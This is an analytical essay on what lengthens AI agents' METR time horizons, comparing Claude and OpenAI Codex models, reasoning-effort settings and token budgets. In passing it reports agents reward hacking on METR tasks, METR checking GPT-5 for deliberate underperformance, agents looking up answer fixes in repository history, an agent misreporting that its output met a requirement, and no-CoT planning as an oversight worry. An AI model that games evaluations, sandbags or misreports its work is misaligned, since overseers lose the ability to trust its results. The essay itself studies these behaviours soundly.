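However, the models also belong to different product lines. Anthropic charged five times as much for Opus 4 as for Sonnet 4, which suggests that Opus models are larger or at least much more expensive to run. The two Claude 4 models give a rough estimate of how much the product line affects the horizon, since Anthropic released them on the same day and METR measured both on TH1. Opus 4's horizon was 86 minutes and Sonnet 4's was 75, a difference of 0.20 doublings. If the product lines differed by the same amount in November, about 1.0 doublings of the gain would remain to be explained,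 or 0.5 on the newer software. A larger model might also benefit more from the same reinforcement learning, in which case the product line would account for more of the gain.

Comparing Opus 4.5 with earlier Opus models avoids that problem, but information about training is still missing. Crediting the gain to agentic training would require knowing how much more of it Opus 4.5 had than Opus 4, and whether reasoning training also increased. Anthropic's account of Opus 4's training includes no amounts for either, so even a complete description of Opus 4.5's training would not show how much each had grown.

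The tasks on which Opus 4.5 improved don't settle the question either. Its success rate on the seven RE-Bench problems was 62%, up from 45% for Sonnet 4.5. These problems require an agent to think of a promising idea, implement it, run the experiment and interpret the result. A model could improve by having better ideas or by wasting fewer experiments, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Reading the transcripts could help show whether Sonnet 4.5 failed mostly because its plans were bad or because it carried out good ones badly.

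GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released five days before Opus 4.5, is a further reason for caution. It belongs to a line that OpenAI trained specifically for agentic programming, yet its horizon was only 0.33 doublings longer than GPT-5's. If an agentic emphasis were enough to produce a gain like that of Opus 4.5, we would expect GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to show a larger one.

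## Did Codex training add to GPT-5's time horizon?

Codex training seems to have added little to GPT-5's time horizon. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a gain of about a quarter of a doubling in three and a half months. The gain was probably small mainly because GPT-5 already had a good deal of agentic training. The Codex models also improved at work that METR's tasks hardly cover, such as reorganising large codebases. But METR's estimates are too imprecise to rule out a much larger gain, and METR has published no horizon for GPT-5-Codex, which would make the fairest comparison.

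### The nearest thing to a controlled comparison

OpenAI made the first models for Codex, its programming agent, by further training a general reasoning model on coding-agent work. Comparing a Codex model with the general model it was trained from is therefore close to a controlled experiment. Comparisons between o1 and o3, or between Claude models, are less informative because o1 and o3 differed in at least two kinds of training and Anthropic disclosed too little to say how its models differed.

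The best comparisons are between o3 and codex-1, which OpenAI released 30 days apart, and between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex, released 39 days apart. Any difference in horizon within either pair would be due mostly to the extra training. METR's list of published horizons includes o3 and GPT-5 but neither of their Codex versions. It also includes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but OpenAI built that model on an updated reasoning model, so its gain over GPT-5 includes any effect of that update.

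### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes codex-1 as a version of o3 trained with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks in a variety of environments. The model learned to run tests repeatedly until they passed, which is a clear case of agentic training. OpenAI also wanted its code to match the style and standards of human programmers, so that people could review and adopt it with little tidying. The agent usually ran for 1 to 30 minutes, and OpenAI's engineers mostly gave it repetitive, well-defined work such as renaming things and writing tests.

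GPT-5, a general-purpose model, followed in August 2025. *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) presents it as OpenAI's best model yet for "coding and agentic tasks". OpenAI worked with start-ups and larger companies to train it on real programming tasks, and fine-tuned it for coding agents, including the command-line version of Codex. OpenAI also worked on its tool use, so that it would recover better from errors and make dozens of calls without losing track of the task. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.1% for o3, and made 45% fewer tool calls. GPT-5 is therefore far from ideal as a control for the effect of Codex training, because it had already received some training for coding agents.

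OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes GPT-5-Codex, released in September, as a version of GPT-5 "further optimized for agentic coding". The training covered building whole projects from scratch, adding features and tests, debugging, reviewing code and large-scale refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The model also varied its effort more than GPT-5 did. On requests from OpenAI staff, it used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5 on the tenth of turns that needed the least text, and spent about twice as long on the tenth that needed the most. OpenAI saw it work for more than seven hours on a single task. As with the long Claude runs, this is the agent's running time, not a time horizon.

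GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in November. According to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025), it was built on an update of the company's "foundational reasoning model", which OpenAI had trained on agentic tasks in software engineering, mathematics and research. So by then even the reasoning model had agentic training. The Codex training added to that, and included proposing code changes, reviewing code and working in Windows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) adds that a simulated user made conflicting edits during training, and OpenAI rewarded the model for leaving them alone.

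OpenAI also trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to use *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which is 400,000 tokens for GPT-5. Hours of commands and error messages can fill it. When a session nears the limit, Codex cuts the history down to its most important parts and continues in a fresh window, repeating this until the task is done. Codex could already compact a conversation in September, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to work across several windows. In OpenAI's tests, it worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours. Of all kinds of agentic training, this one seems the most likely to lengthen a time horizon.

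In announcing these four models, OpenAI did not say how much computation or how many tasks it used in training, so even a clear difference in time horizon would not show how much training produced it.

### METR's tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release and concluded that it, and modest improvements on it, were unlikely to automate AI research or to survive independently of humans. METR gave OpenAI a new checklist of questions about how it had trained the model and what the model could do, and had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating but also helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Deliberate underperformance by GPT-5 would have made its successor's gain look too large.

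METR then had access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks and ran it on the TH1 suite. On 12 November, a week before the release, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing. METR collected its main results after this warning.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 42 min | 0.24 |
| 95% interval | 65–270 min | 75–350 min | – |
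| 80% horizon | 26 min | about 30 min | 0.21 |
| Chance of success on an eight-hour task | 26% | 29% | – |

The last row comes from METR's logistic curve, with each model's slope fitted to its two horizons. The slopes are almost the same, 0.58 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the newer model was slightly better at every task length, with no special improvement on long tasks. METR's January 2026 comparison has slightly different estimates, 138 and 173 minutes, which make the gain 0.33 doublings.

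METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon an on-trend improvement, and its level does lie between the predictions of METR's seven-month and four-month trends. But the gain over GPT-5 is smaller than even the seven-month trend predicts. OpenAI released the two models 104 days apart, and at one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would grow to about 3 hours 12 minutes in that time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of that despite extra agentic training and an updated base model.

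The best estimate is a small improvement. If the errors in the two horizons have a correlation of 0.7, as in the earlier comparisons, the 95% range for the gain runs from a loss of 0.6 doublings to a gain of 1.1, so the true horizon could have doubled or shrunk.

METR also checked whether its scoring had treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max unfairly. Counting reward hacks as successes would raise the model's horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. That figure isn't comparable with GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, because GPT-5 cheated too and METR normally counts clear cheating as failure. METR also found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Without them, the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rises to 3 hours 28 minutes, but GPT-5's also rises by about 28%, so the relative gain is unchanged. Excluding those tasks and also counting the hacks as successes gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes,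 with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours.

Two much longer projects, which METR scored by hand, gave a similar result. One was a program that tells the user when and where to go stargazing, and the other was a text-based adventure game. METR estimates that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. GPT-5 failed at both. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each, three of them with an early version of the model, but in one attempt at the stargazing program it got notably further than GPT-5 had.

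OpenAI assured METR that the capabilities METR had measured were consistent with trends in effective training compute, which usually counts improvements in algorithmic efficiency as well as computation. If so, there is no unexplained jump to attribute to Codex training. Codex training could still have contributed, because it also uses computation and OpenAI did not publish how much of the total it used. OpenAI gave the assurance to help METR judge whether the model might be hiding abilities, not to explain the gain, and METR did not verify it independently.

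### Did the scaffold hide a gain?

METR's result would understate the benefit of Codex training if the model worked best in OpenAI's own software. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only for programming in Codex or something similar, and trained it partly on tasks meant to make it a better collaborator there. But METR estimated a shorter horizon in Codex than in its own scaffold, less than an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks. METR suspects that Codex suits workflows other than those its tasks require. The model also seemed to do worse in a simple scaffold with automatic compaction than in METR's usual one, but METR had spent much less time refining the simple scaffold.

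METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) examined this more carefully on TH1.1. METR already had horizons for GPT-5 in Triframe and for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop. The paper added measurements of GPT-5 in Codex and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, then compared each pair by resampling the results many times and counting how often the product scaffold gave the longer horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably worse for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

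Judging from the transcripts, the products may have had no advantage because people normally use them interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work with a short report and an offer to do more "if you want", although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. In several other runs, it used most of a limited supply of queries in an automated script that did not print the results.

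METR also tested whether a shortage of tokens explained the result, but raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. METR re-scored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected for containing spaces or line breaks. It also thought that prompts telling the agents not to give up early might help moderately.

This experiment used GPT-5 in Codex, not GPT-5-Codex, which may be much better at using that software. The author considered this plausible but doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the horizon. This untested guess still allows for a doubling, which would be a larger gain than GPT-5 made over o3 on either version of METR's suite.

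### Where compaction helped

Compaction made a clearer difference in OpenAI's hacking tests. In its Cyber Range, an agent has to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, from finding a way in to reaching a final objective. OpenAI gave each model 16 trials per scenario. The system card has results for four models on these scenarios:

| Scenario | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
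|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain higher privileges, using valid accounts | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Find a permitted communication channel from a compromised machine | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attack a web application and steal its credentials | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Break into an online retailer's network | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also passed two of four newer scenarios and partly completed a third. It failed the hardest, which combined an unstable connection with the need to gain higher privileges. OpenAI attributes much of the model's improvement in cybersecurity to handling long tasks better. An attacker has to explore many paths, and the commands produce long logs that quickly fill the context window. OpenAI let the model use up to ten context windows in these tests.

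The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction and found no improvement on GPT-5. Both models solved 17 of 18 easy challenges. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 17 medium challenges, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine. GPT-5 also solved one of the six hard challenges, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved none. The contrast with OpenAI's results fits OpenAI's explanation that compaction made the difference, but does not prove it, because Irregular and OpenAI used different challenges. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that compaction helped slightly on average but made performance worse in some settings.

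Compaction should help most when the agent has to process a lot of text, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly from larger token budgets on METR's tasks. It is therefore unsurprising that compaction did little to raise METR's time-horizon estimate.

GPT-5-Codex passed two scenarios that GPT-5 failed, which is arguably the best public evidence that Codex training helps with multi-step work. The two models share a base, and OpenAI had not yet trained its models to work across several context windows. However, the models' success rates may differ only slightly even when one passes a scenario and the other fails it, and GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, also passed one of the two scenarios.

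### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex

The next comparison between a general model and a Codex model shows no sign of a gain. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex both have horizons of nearly six hours on TH1.1. Older figures for both models are too high because METR first published their horizons in February 2026, before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts GPT-5.2 at about 5.9 hours, in a ranking that also includes the corrected figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

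Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent horizons by up to 35%, but the choice should have little effect on the comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Both models attempted the same suite and have about equal horizons, so a different curve would probably move them together. Random error matters more. If both estimates are as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a similar horizon on TH1.1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon could be anywhere from a little over half to about 1.75 times GPT-5.2's.

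This comparison is also weaker than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex. The version numbers differ, so the models may have different bases, and GPT-5.2 may have had as much agentic training as the Codex model. As of May 2026, METR's list of evaluation reports had no entry for either model, so there are no assurances from OpenAI like those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Benchmark scores are not a substitute. *Codex CLI SWE-Bench Scores and Benchmark Results Explained* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a score of 56.8%, apparently for GPT-5.3-Codex, on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI used its own scaffold, so the score is not comparable with scores from the standard test software.

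GPT-5.2 improved considerably on GPT-5, gaining about 0.7 doublings on TH1.1 from GPT-5's January figure of 214 minutes, or about 1.0 if the March correction lowered that figure by the full 20%. OpenAI's time horizons were therefore still growing, but the growth is at least as clear in a general model as in the Codex line.

### Why was the measured gain so small?

More agentic training may do little for the time horizon. It may also help a lot at first, with GPT-5 having already gained most of the benefit. Or Codex training may improve work that METR does not measure. OpenAI's benchmark scores are the best test of this last possibility.

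The table compares closely related models. GPT-5's SWE-bench Verified score comes from Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*. GPT-5's refactoring score and both GPT-5-Codex scores come from TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding*. The rest are from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Models | Test | Earlier model | Later model | Odds multiplied by |
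|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5-Codex | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 74.5% | 1.09 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5-Codex | Refactoring | 33.9% | 51.3% | 2.05 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | SWE-bench Verified | 73.7% | 77.9% | 1.26 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.8% | 58.1% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | 66.3% | 79.9% | 2.02 |

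GPT-5's score here is lower than the 74.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement because OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems, which did not run reliably on its systems.

METR's logistic curve makes it possible to put the horizon on the same scale. With a slope of 0.57, a gain of 0.24 doublings multiplies the odds of success on a task of any given length by

$$e^{0.57 \times 0.24} \approx 1.15.$$

METR's small gain is close to the improvements on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. On refactoring and freelance jobs, the odds of success doubled, which would correspond to a gain of about 1.2 doublings on METR's curve. This conversion is rough because other tests may have a different slope. Still, the comparison suggests that METR's small gain is not an anomaly. Codex models improved modestly on well-specified problems with automatic tests, and much more on some kinds of work that resemble a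 programmer's job.

METR's suite might miss the kind of work in the refactoring test. One task in that test changes 232 files and 3,541 lines of an open-source project to pass a single variable through the whole program. METR's tasks are self-contained so that newcomers can attempt them, and few are likely to involve that much existing code. They also don't involve a user. An agent is more useful if it leaves a colleague's edits alone, writes tidier code or makes fewer mistaken comments in a review, but these improvements don't lengthen its time horizon.

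Some of GPT-5-Codex's gain on the refactoring test may come from familiarity, because the model had practised large-scale refactoring and OpenAI designed the test itself. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at its new "extra high" reasoning setting with its predecessor at "high", which mixes the effect of training with that of more reasoning. When both used the medium setting, the newer model still did better on SWE-bench Verified, with 30% fewer thinking tokens. OpenAI did not publish the same comparison for SWE-Lancer, where the gain was largest. Both models are also Codex models, so the gain reflects OpenAI's later changes rather than what Codex training adds to a general model.

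There is also reason to expect Codex training to help on METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that most HCAST tasks of 1.5 to 3.5 hours are security puzzles or machine-learning engineering, and that OpenAI has openly targeted both abilities in its Codex models. METR also expects that OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max directly on tasks much like those in SWE-bench Verified. If Codex training targeted so many of the skills that METR's suite tests and still lengthened the horizon by only a quarter of a doubling, the differences between the suite and real programming can't fully explain the small gain.

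That leaves GPT-5's earlier training as the most plausible main cause. OpenAI had trained codex-1 on real programming tasks three months before it released GPT-5, and it described GPT-5 in very similar terms. GPT-5's horizon was 0.55 doublings longer than o3's on TH1, about twice the later gain of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This could be because agentic training had diminishing returns and GPT-5 received the more valuable part, or because agentic training never mattered much and GPT-5 improved for other reasons. Distinguishing these explanations would require a version of GPT-5 without agentic training, which OpenAI has not released.

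Even GPT-5's benchmark scores are ambiguous on this point. On τ²-bench, which tests how well models use tools to handle customer-service requests, GPT-5 scored 96.7% on telecom tasks, up from o3's 58.2%. But it scored 81.1% on retail tasks, barely above o3's 80.2%, and 62.6% on airline tasks, slightly below o3's 64.8%. OpenAI's work on tool use evidently helped in some settings, but a general improvement in tool use should have raised all three scores.

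It would be easier to settle the narrower question of whether GPT-5-Codex's time horizon differs from GPT-5's. METR could run GPT-5-Codex on TH1.1 in the scaffold it used for GPT-5, which would take around a thousand runs and a week or two of work. With the usual correlation of 0.7, the two results would have to differ by about 0.8 doublings for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. The correlation is probably higher for two versions of the same model, because they probably succeed and fail on more of the same tasks. With a correlation of 0.9, a difference of about half a doubling would be enough.

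## Does more reasoning at run time lengthen the time horizon?

More reasoning at run time probably lengthens the time horizon, but the effect varies widely between models and tests. In most studies from 2026, agents succeeded more often when the same model reasoned more. Results from 2025 were mixed, particularly for Claude. These studies measured success rates, not time horizons. Models set to reason more usually also take more actions, so the extra reasoning alone may not explain the gains.

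### What the experiment can show

OpenAI increased both training and run-time reasoning between o1 and o3, so comparing the two models cannot separate their effects. Many reasoning models have a setting that turns the chain of thought on or off, or sets an effort level such as low or high. Running one model at two settings, on the same tasks and in the same scaffold, avoids the problem because any difference beyond chance must come from the setting.

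This experiment measures the effect of the reasoning a model does during the task, not the effect of reasoning training. Training changes the model's weights, which are the same at every setting. If reasoning training taught a model to check its first answer, for example, it might still run a test before submitting when the chain of thought is off. The experiment would then show no benefit from run-time reasoning, even though the training had helped a lot. The experiment could also overstate the benefit of run-time reasoning, because a model that has hardly ever been trained to act without a chain of thought may do badly without one for that reason alone.

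Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that effort levels are also products of training. The developers of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, penalised it in training for exceeding a token budget, which on agentic tasks included the text of its tool calls. A model trained this way learns to limit its actions as well as its reasoning.

Sun and colleagues found that on programming tasks OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, the agent called the model 14.7 times per task at low effort and 28.4 times at the highest. Switching reasoning off can also increase the number of calls. On tasks it could always solve, the related GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Thinking and acting can apparently substitute for each other to some extent, since an agent can run a command to see what it does instead of working that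 out in advance.

### Overthinking in early agents

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, February 2025) examined about 4,000 attempts by 19 models at problems from SWE-bench Verified. It defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking feedback from the environment. An overthinking agent might plan at length without acting, issue a chain of commands without waiting for any output, or give up because it predicted failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each attempt for overthinking from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the attempt had succeeded, and the researchers checked its scores against those of four experts on 20 attempts.

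Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer problems. Among reasoning models, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Reasoning models also overthought more on average, scoring 3.5 against 2.2 for other models. This is only a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, because an agent stuck on a hard problem has more reason to plan at length or give up.

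In the same study, o1 solved 21.0% of the problems at low reasoning effort and 29.1% at high effort. Its average overthinking score was also slightly lower at high effort, 2.43 compared with 2.77 at low effort. So overthinking, as the study measures it, is different from thinking for a long time, and the study doesn't support the idea that agents do better with less reasoning.

METR's logistic curve gives a rough idea of what o1's gain might mean for a time horizon. The odds of success rose from 0.27 to 0.41, a factor of 1.54. With the slope of 0.57 from the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max example, that corresponds to

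$$\frac{\ln 1.54}{0.57} \approx 0.76 \text{ doublings}.$$

As with the Codex benchmarks, the conversion is rough.

Changing how o1 called its tools made a larger difference. When Cuadron and colleagues let it use OpenAI's built-in function calling instead of writing its commands as ordinary text, its success rate at high effort rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, or about 1.4 doublings by the same conversion, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. On a separate test of function calling over several turns, scores rose only from 36% to 41%, so they doubted that function calling alone explained the larger gain. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that o1's weakness as an agent came largely from how it handled tools.

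Using the extra computation for more attempts worked about as well as using it for longer reasoning. Running o1 at high effort cost $1,400. Two low-effort attempts at each problem cost $800, and choosing the one with the lower overthinking score gave a success rate of 27.3%. Three attempts cost $1,200 and raised the rate to 30.3%.

### Did thinking help OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's?

In online discussions of METR's results, someone commented that reasoning helped OpenAI's models on agentic software tasks but did not seem to help Anthropic's. A Claude Code user disagreed, saying that its most intensive thinking mode made a difference. Anthropic's own figures gave the first claim some support, since both Claude 4 models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified without extended thinking.

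*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, October 2025) allows a better test. It reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs include three Claude models with reasoning off and on, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort.

The paper's abstract describes "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result. The main text reports that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. The detailed tables contain 37 comparisons for the scaffolds in the main analysis. Accuracy fell in 17 of them, stayed the same in four and rose in 16, about what one would expect if reasoning effort made no consistent difference.

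The results somewhat support the observation when split by developer. More reasoning raised o4-mini's accuracy in 6 of 12 comparisons and lowered it in 4, with an average gain of 4.1 percentage points. For the Claude models, it raised accuracy in 10 of 25 comparisons and lowered it in 13, with an average loss of 1.2 points. But much of this difference comes from two benchmarks. On competitive programming problems, which depend heavily on reasoning, o4-mini rose from 30.9% to 58.0%. On airline customer service, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 54% to 32% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56% to 44%. Without the programming benchmark, o4-mini's average gain is 2.0 points, and without the airline benchmark, the Claude models' average change is close to zero.

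The observation was about agentic software tasks, but the results on those tasks do not support it. Kapoor and colleagues used 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified and two scaffolds, one built for the benchmark (SWE-Agent) and one for general use. The table also includes Claude Opus 4, which was not part of their main comparison.

| Model | Scaffold | Success, less reasoning | Success, more reasoning | Cost, less reasoning | Cost, more reasoning |
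|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SWE-Agent | 54% | 50% | $259 | $248 |
| o4-mini | General | 6% | 2% | $87 | $32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-Agent | 50% | 54% | $403 | $389 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 26% | 24% | $117 | $73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | General | 34% | 30% | $382 | $403 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-Agent | 54% | 54% | $1,790 | $1,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | General | 42% | 46% | $478 | $400 |

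If anything, more reasoning lowered o4-mini's score and made little difference to Claude's. But each difference is at most two problems out of 50, or four points, while a single score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. Most of the results come from single runs.

Surprisingly, the agent that reasoned more cost less in six of the seven comparisons, although the price per token was the same at both settings. It probably took fewer steps, so it had to reread its growing history fewer times. It may have worked more efficiently or given up sooner, but the totals don't show which.

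The comparison between developers is also weak because their settings were not equivalent. Claude's "high" setting allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, a few pages of text, and its lower setting allowed none. o4-mini reasoned at both settings, and OpenAI does not disclose how many tokens each allows. Claude might have gained more with a larger allowance, especially on contest problems.

### Results from 2026

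Newer tests give little support for the supposed difference between the companies. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as co-workers in an organisation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gained 26.3 percentage points from the lowest to the highest effort, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gained 13.5. Both gains are statistically significant. Raising the effort increased reasoning tokens by up to 57 times and turns by up to 3.8 times, and the models whose reasoning increased most also gained most. Opus 5.5's larger gain therefore doesn't mean that Claude makes better use of reasoning.

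Two models from the same company can also respond very differently. *SlackBench* (2026) sets collaborative projects based on real code repositories, and both of the models tested at several effort levels were Claude models running in Claude Code:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.8% | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3% | 45.9% | 48.4% |

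By the conversion used for o1, Opus 4.7's gain would be worth about 1.4 doublings and Sonnet 4.6's about 0.3. The larger figure exceeds the measured horizon gain of nearly every release in 2025. That figure is only a rough guide, though, because the scores are averages over four kinds of task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved even more on *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), from 55% of episodes completed at low effort to 100% at high effort. The exact size of that gain is uncertain because each setting had only 20 episodes. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved on this test.

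In October, Sun and colleagues published the broadest study, which tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three from OpenAI, on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. The models often solved more tasks in total at higher reasoning effort, but every model failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at its highest level that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high, losing eight and gaining five. However, Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per level. When they repeated some tasks four times on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. There is therefore little evidence that extra reasoning makes an agent worse at particular tasks.

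Some of the apparent gain from higher effort came from agents looking up the answers. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro let agents read each project's history, which included the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models did worse at their highest effort in the corrected version. Such a gain would not lengthen a time horizon if METR caught the cheating.

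The agents also checked their work more at higher effort, both on tasks they solved and on tasks they failed. On one task, GPT-5.6-sol reported at its highest effort that its output met a numerical requirement, but the grader rejected the output. The low-effort attempt passed. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) similarly reports that extra effort improved only some measures of quality for Claude Code and Codex, and that the agents remained overconfident about their results. Poor self-assessment is likely to matter more on long tasks, where an agent may build hours of work on an early mistake.

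A flat result can also mean that the test was too easy to show a gain. Claude Opus 5 scored the same at all five effort levels in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), but it already had full marks on both tasks at its default setting. The best agents solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026), so repeating the 2025 comparisons there with current models would reveal very little.

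*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing reasoning effort with extra tools such as browser-based testing. The study is observational, and giving a model more tools is different from training it to use them, so the result doesn't show that reasoning training matters more than agentic training.

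### What larger token budgets bought

Allowing an agent more tokens in total is another way to increase computation at run time. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little from its budget of 32 million tokens beyond the first five million. To estimate the horizon at smaller budgets, METR reused the existing attempts and counted any still unfinished at a given number of tokens as failures. This method shows what would happen if METR stopped the agent early, but not how the agent would behave if it knew from the start that it had fewer tokens and planned accordingly.

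Token budgets are hard to compare across models. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had no option for generating several responses to one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. Part of the 32 million tokens therefore went to this overhead and not to additional work. Some models' curves also rise at the end because METR reminds an agent to submit its solution when it has almost run out of tokens.

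In METR's April 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a shorter time horizon than o3 and o4-mini, and it had two million tokens per attempt while they had 16 million. The smaller budget is unlikely to explain o3's lead. METR staff said they had chosen two million because agents' performance seemed to level off well before that point, though they acknowledged that the choice might be out of date. A larger budget also helped the later Claude Opus 4.5 very little.

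These results say little about the value of thinking, because most of the tokens an agent uses may not be thought. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, and the model rereads the whole history before the next step. After 100 steps it has produced or received only 100,000 new tokens, but it has processed

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 5{,}050{,}000$$

tokens in total. If rereading counts, a large token budget mainly lets an agent work for longer, while a higher effort setting lets it think more at each step. An agent can stop benefiting from one and still benefit from the other. The plateau at five million tokens also belongs to a model with a horizon of less than three hours, and AISI's finding that longer tasks need far more computation suggests that later models will need larger budgets.

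### Time horizons without a chain of thought

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of tasks that models can complete without a chain of thought, using 43 benchmarks and METR's definition of a time horizon. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about three minutes, and these horizons have doubled roughly every year since 2019. The researchers were mainly concerned with oversight, because people can't read a model's plans if it can plan at length without writing anything down.

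*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the method to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers tested on 37 of the benchmarks in September 2026. They told the model to answer immediately and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Their best guess is a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, in line with AISI's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. That would be 2.3 to 3.7 doublings from GPT-5.5's three minutes. The earlier data ran to April 2026, so the yearly trend predicted less than half a doubling by September.

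That estimate depends heavily on assumed results for benchmarks that do not exist. Astra answered at least 98% of the questions correctly on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it begins to fail. Fitting a curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives an estimated horizon of 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit on the estimate. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. The median estimate is 1.1 hours with only one imaginary benchmark, of two-hour tasks, and 16 minutes with twenty.

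The scores themselves are better evidence of progress. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the score rose from 28% to 92%. Astra had a different system prompt, which helped it answer without reasoning, so part of the improvement may be due to elicitation.

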